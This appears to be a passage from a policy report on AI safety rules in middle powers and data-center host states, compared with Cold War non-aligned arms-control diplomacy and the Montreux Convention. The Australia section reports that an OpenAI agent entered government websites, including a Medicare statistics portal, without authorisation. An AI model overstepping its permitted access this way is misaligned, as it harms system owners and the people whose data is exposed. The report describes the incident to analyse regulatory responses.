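Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. The sample includes the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, the team searched statutes, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, using AI to help with much of the extraction, and experts on each jurisdiction checked the results. They also recorded when a full search found nothing.

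They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but the number a government had issued was a poor guide to how many were legally binding. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Of which binding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |

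Binding law on evaluation is especially scarce. Of 136 provisions on the subject, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI. The paper's detailed findings treat Korea as an exception to the abstract's claim that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on developers, and that seems the better reading. Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires a model to meet two other tests, so a model could be subject to the European duties but not the Korean ones.

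Most of the provisions also don't define what passing would mean. Ninety of the 136 allow self-assessment. Only two, both non-binding, mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the kind of test a host would need for biological weapons. Eleven jurisdictions have a safety institute or another evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers submit them voluntarily.

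The Emirati rules come closer to imposing a condition on both American and Chinese providers than the number of binding rules suggests. In 2026 the country's central bank issued guidance that calls for qualified external experts to review the cybersecurity of outside AI providers every year. The guidance is legally only advice, but Schwab and colleagues consider it binding in practice because a bank that ignored it would risk its license. Since it applies to the central bank's licensees and, through them, to foreign suppliers, an American and a Chinese company selling AI to the same Emirati bank would both face the review, wherever their data centers were.

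The review covers cybersecurity but not what a model could help someone do. The Emirates have no provision on reporting serious AI incidents, though the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, established in June 2026, might enforce one. It is one of only four AI-specific bodies in the sample with enforcement powers.

The mapping covers only what the texts require, so these comparisons don't show whether anyone complies. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there read ministry guidance as "obey", which would make Japan's zero misleading. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well, and they left out defense and national security, where a host might keep its strictest rules for data centers.

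### Leicht's case against regulating developers from outside

Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers and AI, thinks that rules of this kind do little to constrain frontier developers. According to Schwab and colleagues' account of his 2026 essays, implementation of the AI Act has slipped repeatedly, and enforcing it against a frontier developer would be politically fragile. An international agreement would not help, because the US government treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Countries could once regulate foreign technology companies without much attention from politicians, but AI is now too prominent for that.

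Leicht also expects middle powers to grow weaker, because AI will disrupt their economies while most of the gains go to countries with frontier developers. He thinks they should focus on how people and organizations use AI within their borders, and that trying to constrain development from outside is counterproductive.

In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and President Emmanuel Macron of France looked for a way to get access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The EU's main threat against a developer is to keep its model out of Europe, and that threat is much weaker when European leaders are asking Washington for access to the model.

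Schwab and colleagues answer that most of these states have already done what Leicht recommends. Of the 127 prohibitions in their data, 90 concern how someone uses AI and 24 concern what a system can do. Most duties apply to banks, government agencies, online platforms and others that use AI. They think this may be a deliberate choice and should not count as a failure to regulate developers. They also argue that governments can close gaps in their own law, such as an evaluation institute's lack of powers, before any international agreement on dangerous abilities.

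This answer defends what middle powers have done, but it doesn't show that they can make a developer change a model. The code of practice is better evidence against Leicht, since five of the largest American companies agreed to detailed safety terms that they could have refused, as Meta did. It is still weak evidence, because several of these companies already had safety policies and may have given up little.

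His argument may also apply less well to a country that hosts data centers than to one that is only a market. A developer with thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi has assets there that a regulator can reach. But Washington's control over future chip deliveries weakens the Emirati regulator in much the same way as its control over models weakens the European one.

In an earlier essay for AI Frontiers, Leicht suggested that middle powers had somewhat more leverage. He wrote that a great power's strategy might suffer if it pushed important partners into the rival's camp or left them unwilling to adopt its rules. This would help a host that wants a safety evaluation only if Washington thought the host was ready to leave the American camp over it, and few hosts would give up their chips for a safety test.

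### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had a stronger reason than most countries to make demands. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that uses computers on its own, got into government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

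Australia had 45 provisions in the mapping, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. None of its binding provisions was a general rule on AI or required developers to report serious AI incidents. The government therefore had little AI law to invoke when OpenAI's warning arrived late.

OpenAI responded anyway. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that by early October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologized before a parliamentary committee and set out new internal measures against rogue agents. Anthropic appeared before the same committee. But OpenAI chose its new measures itself, and no Australian regulator could check them.

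The government commissioned a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a law for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

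Nothing in the announcement is binding yet. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Some of the recommendations ask it only to consider or explore an idea, such as a criminal offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the June incident. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

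The review also recommends that the government "maximise leverage with frontier AI firms" by continuing to encourage them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. The country still hosts little AI computing, so it has little of this leverage so far. To gain more, it would have to attract the companies it is about to regulate, in competition with countries that demand less of them.

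The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that the breach had also intensified scrutiny of data center approvals, and that laws from 2027 might bring stricter oversight of the sites. If Australia wrote its evaluation duty into those approvals, it would be imposing a kind of hosting condition that no state is yet known to have adopted.

Leicht worries that AI's prominence makes Washington quicker to defend its companies. In Australia, however, the prominence of one incident helped the regulating side by giving ministers a public reason to demand evaluations and making it awkward for OpenAI to object. This effect may fade before parliament votes, and it mainly affects American companies. Albanese's phrase, companies "operating in Australia", would clearly cover OpenAI but might not cover a Chinese developer whose open-weight model an Australian firm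 had downloaded.

### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that the United States and other democracies cooperate on AI infrastructure. They suggest that these countries fast-track one another's investments, coordinate industrial policy where they depend on non-democratic countries for supplies such as critical minerals, jointly research the safety and security of frontier models, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting.

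A coalition that included the United States would largely solve the undercutting problem, because providers could no longer avoid the condition by building there. It could also encourage compliance by fast-tracking providers that met the common reporting standard, since opening a few months sooner is worth far more to them than the reporting would cost.

In exchange, members would have to agree to terms acceptable to Washington. The coalition also aims to outcompete authoritarian powers, so it is poorly suited to applying the same safety test to American and Chinese companies. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would presumably be outside it and could offer Chinese and American providers easier terms.

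### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron hosted on November 9, 2026, has no such aim. Any government or company can endorse it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as endorsers on the first day. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which explains the added countries but not Sakana AI's absence.

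Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on either list, and Malaysia is on neither.

The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control. They will support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase that lets a company decline. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective means of enforcement.

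The signatories' commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" could still be useful to a host. If Bahrain adopted an evaluation standard for models in its data centers, it could remind Microsoft and OpenAI of that promise, though it could not take them to court over it. The common framework might help more in the long run, because a small state could adopt a test that the large developers had helped to design.

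### What common hosting terms would need

There seems to be no public plan for a group of host states to adopt a shared safety condition for data centers. Such a plan could borrow its test from the Paris framework and its reward, faster grid connections for providers that pass, from the Carnegie coalition.

It would also need the hosts to accept one another's results. If five countries each required a separate $42 million audit, a provider with a site in every one would pay $210 million, nearly as much as the demanding evaluation in the first example. A single audit accepted by all five would cost the provider $42 million and leave it little reason to look for sites elsewhere. The evaluation could work as described earlier for a single host, with one approved evaluator for the whole group.

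The group would have to include countries with the electricity and fast construction that American companies want. The November rule leaves hosts little to offer large Chinese developers, so the group would also need a market condition like the EU's, requiring companies to pass the test before selling to the members' ministries, banks and telecom firms.

Washington could also try to break up the group by offering one member easier access to chips. In the illustration, an agreement among three of the ten hosts would fail if one left, because the provider would move, but an agreement among five would still hold if two left.

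## Non-aligned states in nuclear arms control

During the Cold War, several governments outside the American and Soviet alliances tried to persuade both superpowers to limit their nuclear weapons and open their armed forces to inspection. Some, such as Sweden, were neutral European states. Others, such as India and Egypt, had helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly former colonies that refused to join either side. They all had less to bargain with than a country that hosts data centers, because neither superpower needed their land or electricity to build a weapon. They could offer a compromise text, scientific expertise or a vote at the United Nations.

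### The test-ban memorandum of April 1962

In 1961 the UN General Assembly set up a disarmament committee with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. When the committee met in Geneva the next year, the nuclear powers disagreed about how to detect secret underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The American and British draft treaty called for an international network of control posts and 12 to 20 inspections a year. The Soviet draft allowed no inspections and relied on each country's own instruments.

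On April 16, 1962, the eight non-aligned states proposed a compromise. National observation posts would send their readings to an international commission of "highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962). If the commission found a suspicious event, it would consult the country concerned, which "could invite" the commission to visit the site.

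The Soviet government accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks three days later, and the American delegate called it "one of the bases". By May 3 the two sides were arguing over the words "could invite", as the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) shows. The Soviet delegate took the words to mean that inspectors could come only if the country chose to invite them, while the American delegate thought the country had to let them in. The text partly supported both readings, since it also mentioned an obligation. The memorandum did not settle the commission's size, voting rules or funding, and Ethiopia's delegate had already explained that it was "not a blueprint for a treaty".

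The eight non-aligned states could have said which reading of the memorandum was right, but they avoided taking sides. One delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the eight would accept any interpretation the nuclear powers agreed on, provided it ended all tests. This kept them on good terms with both sides but also let each side claim to support the memorandum without changing its position.

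The American delegation did so deliberately. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* of May 1962 reports that the delegation had given up nothing while "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". The delegation had also deterred the eight non-aligned states from stepping in by turning the talks into a quarrel over interpretation. Its main worry was that Moscow might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum, so it advised that any new American proposal refer to the memorandum "at least superficially". At that stage, the eight had influenced how Washington presented its policy but had not changed the policy itself.

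A delegate told the United Nations that the sponsors' text had not been used entirely as they intended but had "certainly unfrozen the situation". This was partly true of the Soviet Union, which had dropped its objection to an international commission. According to the IAEA, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 that he might accept two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled again early in 1963.

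### How the nuclear powers settled it in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then negotiated without the eight. They began in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an American organization that records diplomats' oral histories. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance without inspectors. It allowed underground tests, so the three powers did not have to solve the inspection problem that the eight had worked on.

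One of two drafts under discussion in 1962 had already proposed banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, without inspections. At the end of May 1963, 34 American senators proposed a resolution urging a partial ban. The National Security Archive considers the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a major success for public health, because it ended fallout from the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but also a failure to achieve the comprehensive ban that negotiators had sought for years.

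Historians disagree about how much credit Sweden deserves. In *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, edited by Lottaz and Iwama, Thomas Jonter argues that Swedish mediation, backed by 29 other non-aligned states, helped to break the deadlock over a nuclear test ban. Sweden had run an ambitious nuclear weapons program, and its scientists told the superpowers that instruments could detect tests from afar. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, made that case in Geneva, and her husband, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, telephoned Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Jonter adds that it would be naive to credit Sweden alone, because the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had convinced Washington that a treaty was in its interest.

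In another chapter, Jonathan Hunt attributes the treaty mainly to what the superpowers wanted. Kennedy's government hoped to improve relations with Moscow and to isolate China before its first nuclear test. An American government analysis of June 1963 proposed a worldwide coalition against countries that tested above ground, including "many of the key non-aligned countries". The wife of the Soviet foreign minister said the treaty would provide a basis for calling China to account. In Hunt's account, the superpowers valued the non-aligned states more as signatories than as mediators.

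Hunt's explanation fits the treaty's final text better, because Sweden's detection work was most useful for underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. Jonter's evidence shows that senior Americans listened to Swedish scientists, but not that they would have rejected a partial ban without their advice.

### The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The non-aligned states had more to withhold in the next negotiation, which produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to work toward disarmament. The superpowers could stop giving weapons to other countries on their own, but they needed other governments, above all those that could build a bomb, to sign a treaty that legally bound them not to acquire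 one.

Neutral Ireland had proposed the basic idea of a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and by the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted a treaty. The eight non-aligned states set out their conditions in a joint memorandum on September 15, 1965, which is listed in the United Nations record of that year's talks. They wanted any ban to be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce existing stocks. In November the General Assembly adopted their principle that a treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations".

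The group found it harder to agree on a negotiating position. At a meeting described in the Wilson Center's *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967), Mexico's representative urged the eight to settle on a minimum common stand. He warned that once the superpowers had agreed on a draft, nobody could change it. Egypt's representative refused, saying that the eight were an informal gathering and his government wanted to remain free to speak for itself.

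The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on August 24, 1967. Mexico still changed them with amendments it proposed alone in September. The table, based on Hunt and Jonter, shows what the main demands achieved.

| Demand | Who pressed for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on all nuclear tests | Sweden and the other seven | Not in the treaty |
| An end to making nuclear material for weapons | Sweden | Not in the treaty |
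| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian sites too | Sweden and Egypt | Not required |
| A binding disarmament clause | Mexico and Sweden | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico | Article IV |
| A reference to ending the manufacture and improvement of weapons | Mexico | Refused |
| Protection against nuclear attack or threats | India | A separate Security Council resolution |

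The superpowers' draft mentioned disarmament talks only as an intention. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted the pledge in the body of the treaty, where it would bind the signatories. Article VI now requires them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or number of weapons to give up. According to Lodgaard, a Norwegian specialist, many people at the time understood the "early date" wording to mean a comprehensive test ban. Countries adopted such a treaty in 1996, 28 years later.

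The need for votes helped Mexico win further changes to the treaty in May 1968. The treaty required the General Assembly's approval, and Latin America and Africa had 56 votes between them, almost half of the 119 in Hunt's final tally. The American ambassador thought about 80 countries would vote in favor, and his Soviet colleague expected 60. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Alfonso García Robles, told them that his revisions would bring the number above 100. The Americans and Soviets accepted stronger wording on scientific cooperation and a reference to the UN Charter, but rejected the phrase on making and improving weapons, which would have effectively frozen their own arsenals. The treaty received 94 votes, with 4 against and 21 abstentions.

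The superpowers agreed to provide technical help, which was a small concession, and to add wording on disarmament that let them set the pace. The non-aligned states probably caused both changes, since the original draft contained neither and the superpowers needed their votes. But the limits on arsenals came from bilateral talks that Washington and Moscow started themselves.

### What Sweden and India could threaten

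Sweden made the more forceful threat. Myrdal and the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, argued that Sweden might have to build its own bomb if the nuclear powers would not promise to disarm. But the threat was much weaker by the time the treaty text was final. In a 1967 poll, 73% of Swedes opposed nuclear weapons for their country and 19% were in favor. On May 22, 1968, while diplomats in New York were still discussing the treaty, the Swedish government told parliament that acquiring nuclear weapons was not in the country's interest.

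In December 1969, members of the Swedish parliament proposed that Sweden leave the treaty if the nuclear powers had not clarified their disarmament plans by its first review, due five years after it took effect. Parliament rejected the idea as useless and chose to ratify without a deadline, although Myrdal had called Article VI a "promissory note". A host would be in a similar position if it accepted an AI developer's promise to arrange an outside evaluation later, without a deadline or a right to close the site.

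India had stronger reasons to refuse. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, argued that a treaty should apply first to the countries already building up their arsenals. In February 1967 the Indian government sent an envoy to Moscow, Paris, London and Washington to ask for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack or threat. The Soviet foreign minister offered quick action through the Security Council, but neither superpower would guarantee India's defense, and India did not want to give up non-alignment for a military alliance.

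India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built nuclear weapons. Its refusal was credible because it could provide for its own security, but refusing did not make the superpowers disarm or prevent the treaty from taking effect. Similarly, a host state can refuse a data center without changing how the developer trains its models elsewhere.

Lottaz and Iwama argue that describing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a deal between superpowers is incomplete, because neutral and non-aligned states played a bigger part than historians had recognized. Hunt, in the same book, calls these states "architects as well as prisoners" of the treaty and thinks it strengthened American and Soviet dominance. Both judgments rest partly on Mexico's amendments. Lottaz and Iwama's argument is stronger on the wording of the treaty, and Hunt's is stronger on who had to give up weapons.

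### The offer to monitor test sites

Between 1984 and 1986, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on both superpowers to stop nuclear testing and offered to help monitor the test sites. Their group, the Six-Nation Initiative, was not entirely non-aligned, because Greece belonged to NATO, the American-led alliance. The six recalled three earlier letters in their *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno* (1986) to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent a parallel letter to President Reagan. They also adopted a joint declaration in Ixtapa, Mexico, on August 7, 1986, according to the United Nations.

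Moscow had already stopped testing on its own, so an internationally monitored halt suited its policy. Time reported that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on December 5, 1985, saying American inspectors could investigate suspected cheating if the United States joined the halt. The magazine called the Soviet pause "rather self-serving" but said the offer had persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to discuss a test ban. It credited Gorbachev with that change, not the six governments.

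The six found Reagan's reply encouraging, and in their *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno* they thanked him for his detailed and concrete ideas on nuclear testing. Reagan wanted better measurement of tests. In March 1986 he invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to monitor an American test and study CORRTEX, a method of measuring the size of an underground explosion. He said that if the two countries agreed on a verification system using such a method, he would move toward ratifying two older treaties that limited nuclear explosions. But he still refused to halt testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*.

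The six states failed to get the halt to nuclear testing they wanted, and the superpowers discussed verification with each other. Neutral monitors could have addressed the American complaint that Soviet promises were hard to check, but they could not change Washington's wish to continue testing. An AI developer might likewise accept a neutral evaluator if its only worry was that a rival would learn its secrets, but it would have no reason to accept one if it objected to giving a foreign government the power to reject its model.

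### Military inspections and the neutral states

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) concluded talks that had begun in January 1984 among the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European country except Albania. The participants promised to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead, admit foreign observers and accept inspections of military activities on their territory. For the first time, the Soviet Union gave foreign countries an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its borders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

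Neutral countries had helped put such measures on the agenda more than a decade earlier. Darilek (1998) explains that they resented being excluded from talks in Vienna between the two alliances. At the wider European conference that led to the Helsinki agreement of 1975, they insisted on practical steps to build confidence between armed forces, although the superpowers did not really welcome such steps.

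Sweden hosted the later talks, but it is hard to credit the neutral states with the inspections. NATO governments wanted concrete measures, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations, and this dispute took up most of the first 18 months. A meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva gave the talks political support. The decisive change came in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union became willing to accept inspectors. The neutral states had helped create a forum where it could make that concession, but their pressure had not been enough to bring it about.

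Lottaz and Iwama, drawing on research by Thomas Fischer, give the neutrals more credit for the wider European process. Fischer found that their dealings with the two alliances contributed to its success, although their cooperation arose more from a mix of pressures and opportunities than from a long-term plan. There is also some doubt about how much the Stockholm inspections achieved. Lundin points out that countries had to accept very few of them, so their main value lay in establishing the principle and building confidence that governments meant to comply. He also says that military leaders in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted inspections.

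### Sweden's seismic experts and the test-ban network

Sweden's most lasting contribution was its work on detecting underground explosions. In 1966 it invited scientists from countries including Japan, India, Australia and Canada to discuss how to share seismic data. The newspaper report *Swedish Disarmament Bid* described the aim as a "detection club". Sweden opened a seismic station at Hagfors in 1969.

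In spring 1976 Sweden formally proposed a group of experts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the successor to the eighteen-nation committee. The members set up the group on July 22, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The group designed a system in which seismic observatories around the world would send their readings to international data centers. Conference records show that Sweden offered to host one of these centers. The experts then ran large trials of the system into the 1990s.

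Governments could do this technical work without first agreeing to end testing. When they began negotiating a comprehensive ban, their mandate, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the group's work into account. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods planned for the treaty, largely because of the group's work. The other three were meant to detect radioactive material, sound waves in the air and sound waves in the sea. Ringdal was not a neutral judge, since he had been the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years, according to the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR. But the negotiators' mandate supports his view that the work was important.

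The group helped make a ban verifiable, but the nuclear powers still decided when to negotiate one. Countries inside the alliances also contributed to seismic monitoring. In 1968 Norway, a NATO member, agreed to host a large seismic station. The United States paid for it and was particularly interested in Soviet tests.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* puts the system at about 90% complete. The treaty is still not in force because eight countries whose approval it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*. The network can detect a suspicious explosion, but no country can demand a site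 inspection under the treaty until it takes effect. Only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons this century, according to NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

States that host data centers could begin similar work before they agree on any condition for providers. Research on detecting AI training from a whole site's power use has relied on simulated data. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia could invite operators to supply real measurements, with commercial details removed, and test the method at sites used by companies from both blocs. They would know how often it gave false alarms before writing it into a permit.

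### Where the comparison with AI hosting breaks down

Technical competence would help an AI host as it helped Sweden, whose scientists could challenge the superpowers' claims about what instruments could detect. A host with capable evaluators could challenge a developer's claims about its model. But the evaluators would need to be acceptable to both blocs. The Emirates have made this harder by joining Pax Silica, the American-led technology coalition, and building a monitoring system for Washington. Beijing might suspect that an Emirati evaluator would pass on what it learned about a Chinese model.

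Private ownership of AI systems changes the bargaining. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own weapons, and a small state could hardly offer them enough money to accept an inspection. An AI company might accept an evaluation in order to open a data center six months sooner. However, its home government can forbid it to cooperate, so a host may have to satisfy both the company and the government on each side, whereas Sweden had to satisfy only the government.

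A nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders, so Sweden could monitor Soviet tests from Hagfors. A training run sends out no comparable signal, and someone can copy a model's weights to another country after an inspector has left. But the chips are on the host's own territory, so Malaysia can require a data center in Johor to admit inspectors as a condition of its permit. The scientists in the 1962 proposal would have needed a Soviet invitation to visit a suspected test site.

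## Host states that set rules for foreign forces

The non-aligned states at the Geneva talks had no territory that either superpower needed, but some other lesser powers controlled places where great powers wanted to send warships or weapons. Turkey governs passage into the Black Sea, New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and Latin American countries banned nuclear weapons from their region. Their position resembles that of a state hosting data centers because they decided what foreigners could bring onto their territory and on what terms.

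### Who may sail into the Black Sea

Warships can reach the Black Sea from the Mediterranean only through the Turkish Straits, which include the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. After the First World War, the victors demilitarized the shores and put an international commission in charge of passage. Turkey regained control in 1936 at a conference in Montreux, Switzerland. The Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936) reprints the resulting treaty. Under it, merchant ships of any country pass freely in peacetime, and Turkey may charge them only for listed services, such as lighthouses. The limits on warships depend on whether their country has a Black Sea coast.

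| Peacetime rule | Black Sea navies | Outside navies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Turkey | 8 days | 8 days, preferably 15 |
| Large warships | May pass one at a time, with up to two destroyers | May not pass; light warships can be up to 10,000 tons |
| Submarines | May pass to join their base or for repairs | May not pass |
| Total allowed in the Black Sea | No limit | 30,000 tons, rising to 45,000 if the strongest local fleet grows |
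| Share for any one country | No limit | Two-thirds of the total |
| Length of stay | No limit | 21 days |

Apart from the large ships of Black Sea navies, foreign warships in the Turkish straits at any one time may not number more than nine or exceed 15,000 tons in total. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now gives the limits in the Black Sea as 45,000 tons for all outside navies combined and 30,000 for any one of them. If each destroyer in an American squadron counted as 8,000 tons, two together would exceed the limit for the straits, so they would have to pass through one by one. Three could be in the Black Sea at once, and each would have to leave within three weeks.

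When Turkey is neutral in a war, Article 19 bars the warring countries' warships from passing, except those returning to their bases or acting under certain treaty obligations. If Turkey is at war, or considers itself in imminent danger of war, its government decides which warships may pass.

Turkey can check most of this by watching the ships. A foreign government has to give the name, type and destination of each ship in advance, and the commander reports the exact composition of the force on arrival. Turkey passes the advance details to the other parties. Disputes are more likely over how a ship is classified. In 1976 the Soviet Union sent the *Kiev*, which carried aircraft, through the straits as an "anti-submarine cruiser", and Turkey accepted the label. A host that requires tests only for "frontier" models should likewise expect some developers to avoid the tests by labeling their models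 as something else.

### Why Britain and the Soviet Union accepted Turkish control

Turkey had been asking for the right to fortify the straits since 1933. *Great Powers and the Straits* (Akgün, 1994) uses British archives to show that Britain first refused because its navy feared that Turkish guns would hinder any operation against the Soviet Union and that a fortified Turkey would be harder to pressure. Two years later, with Italy threatening British interests in the Mediterranean, the Foreign Office and the navy agreed that Turkey's friendship mattered more than these concerns.

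Turkey made its formal request on April 11, 1936, five weeks after Hitler had sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in breach of two treaties. Asking for negotiations made a good impression, but Turkey's foreign minister also told the British that Turkey might have to act within "days and hours". Turkey could probably have occupied the shores without permission, so a British refusal might not have kept the guns out and would have lost Britain a possible ally.

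The Soviet government wanted to keep outside fleets out of the Black Sea, where Allied ships had bombarded its ports between 1918 and 1920, while letting its own fleet leave. Britain wanted rules that treated Soviet and outside fleets more equally. The Turkish draft satisfied neither. The Spectator's *Progress at Montreux* (1936) called the conference an "old-fashioned Anglo-Russian duel". The dispute was mainly about passage during a war in which Turkey was neutral. Britain would accept either free passage for every country at war or passage for none, unless the League of Nations had authorized it. The Soviet delegation also wanted an exception for ships acting under private defense pacts. France proposed limiting that exception to pacts that Turkey had joined, and both sides agreed.

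The rivals also disagreed about who should decide that Turkey was in danger. The Soviet delegate wanted the League to decide. The British, according to Akgün, proposed giving Turkey more power than it had originally sought. Under the final text, Turkey could judge the danger itself, but the League's Council could overrule it by a two-thirds vote if a majority of the convention's signatories agreed. That check has lapsed because the League no longer exists.

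Britain and the Soviet Union could each accept Turkish control of the straits because it kept the other from controlling them. A host might become an acceptable evaluator of AI models for the same reason, since neither the American nor the Chinese government would trust a laboratory run by the other. But Britain also needed Turkey's help against Italy, and the American government has no comparable need for Malaysia's help.

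### Turkey's use of the convention since 2022

Fanack's *Montreux Convention Turkey's Card in the Ukrainian Crisis* notes that the convention protected the Soviet coast during the Second World War by closing the straits to Axis warships. Moscow nevertheless demanded changes after the war, including a share in defending the straits. Turkey refused, and withstood Soviet pressure by accepting American military aid and joining NATO in 1952. Yet it kept the convention, which restricted its new allies' navies more than the Soviet navy.

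The United States never signed the convention but has generally kept to its limits. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Washington has been among those calling for changes because it thinks the terms favor the Russian navy.

In early February 2022, six Russian landing ships and a submarine entered the Black Sea for an exercise. The Montreux Convention entitled them to do so, as Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College explains in the Lieber Institute's *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War*. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and Ukraine asked Turkey to close the straits. Turkey's foreign minister called the invasion a war on February 27, which made Article 19 of the convention apply, and Turkey announced the closure the next day. The convention had allowed part of the Russian buildup before the invasion, and it limited reinforcements after the closure.

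Russia complied. It had planned to send four ships through the straits on February 27 and 28, three of them not registered to Black Sea bases, but dropped the plan when Turkey objected, according to DW's *Could Turkey close its waterway to the Russian navy?* (2022). USNI News' *Turkey Closes Bosphorus, Dardanelles Straits to Warships* (2022) judged that the closure probably also kept out two Russian cruisers then in the Mediterranean. When Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, a cruiser of the same class, in April 2022, Russia could not bring in either cruiser to replace it.

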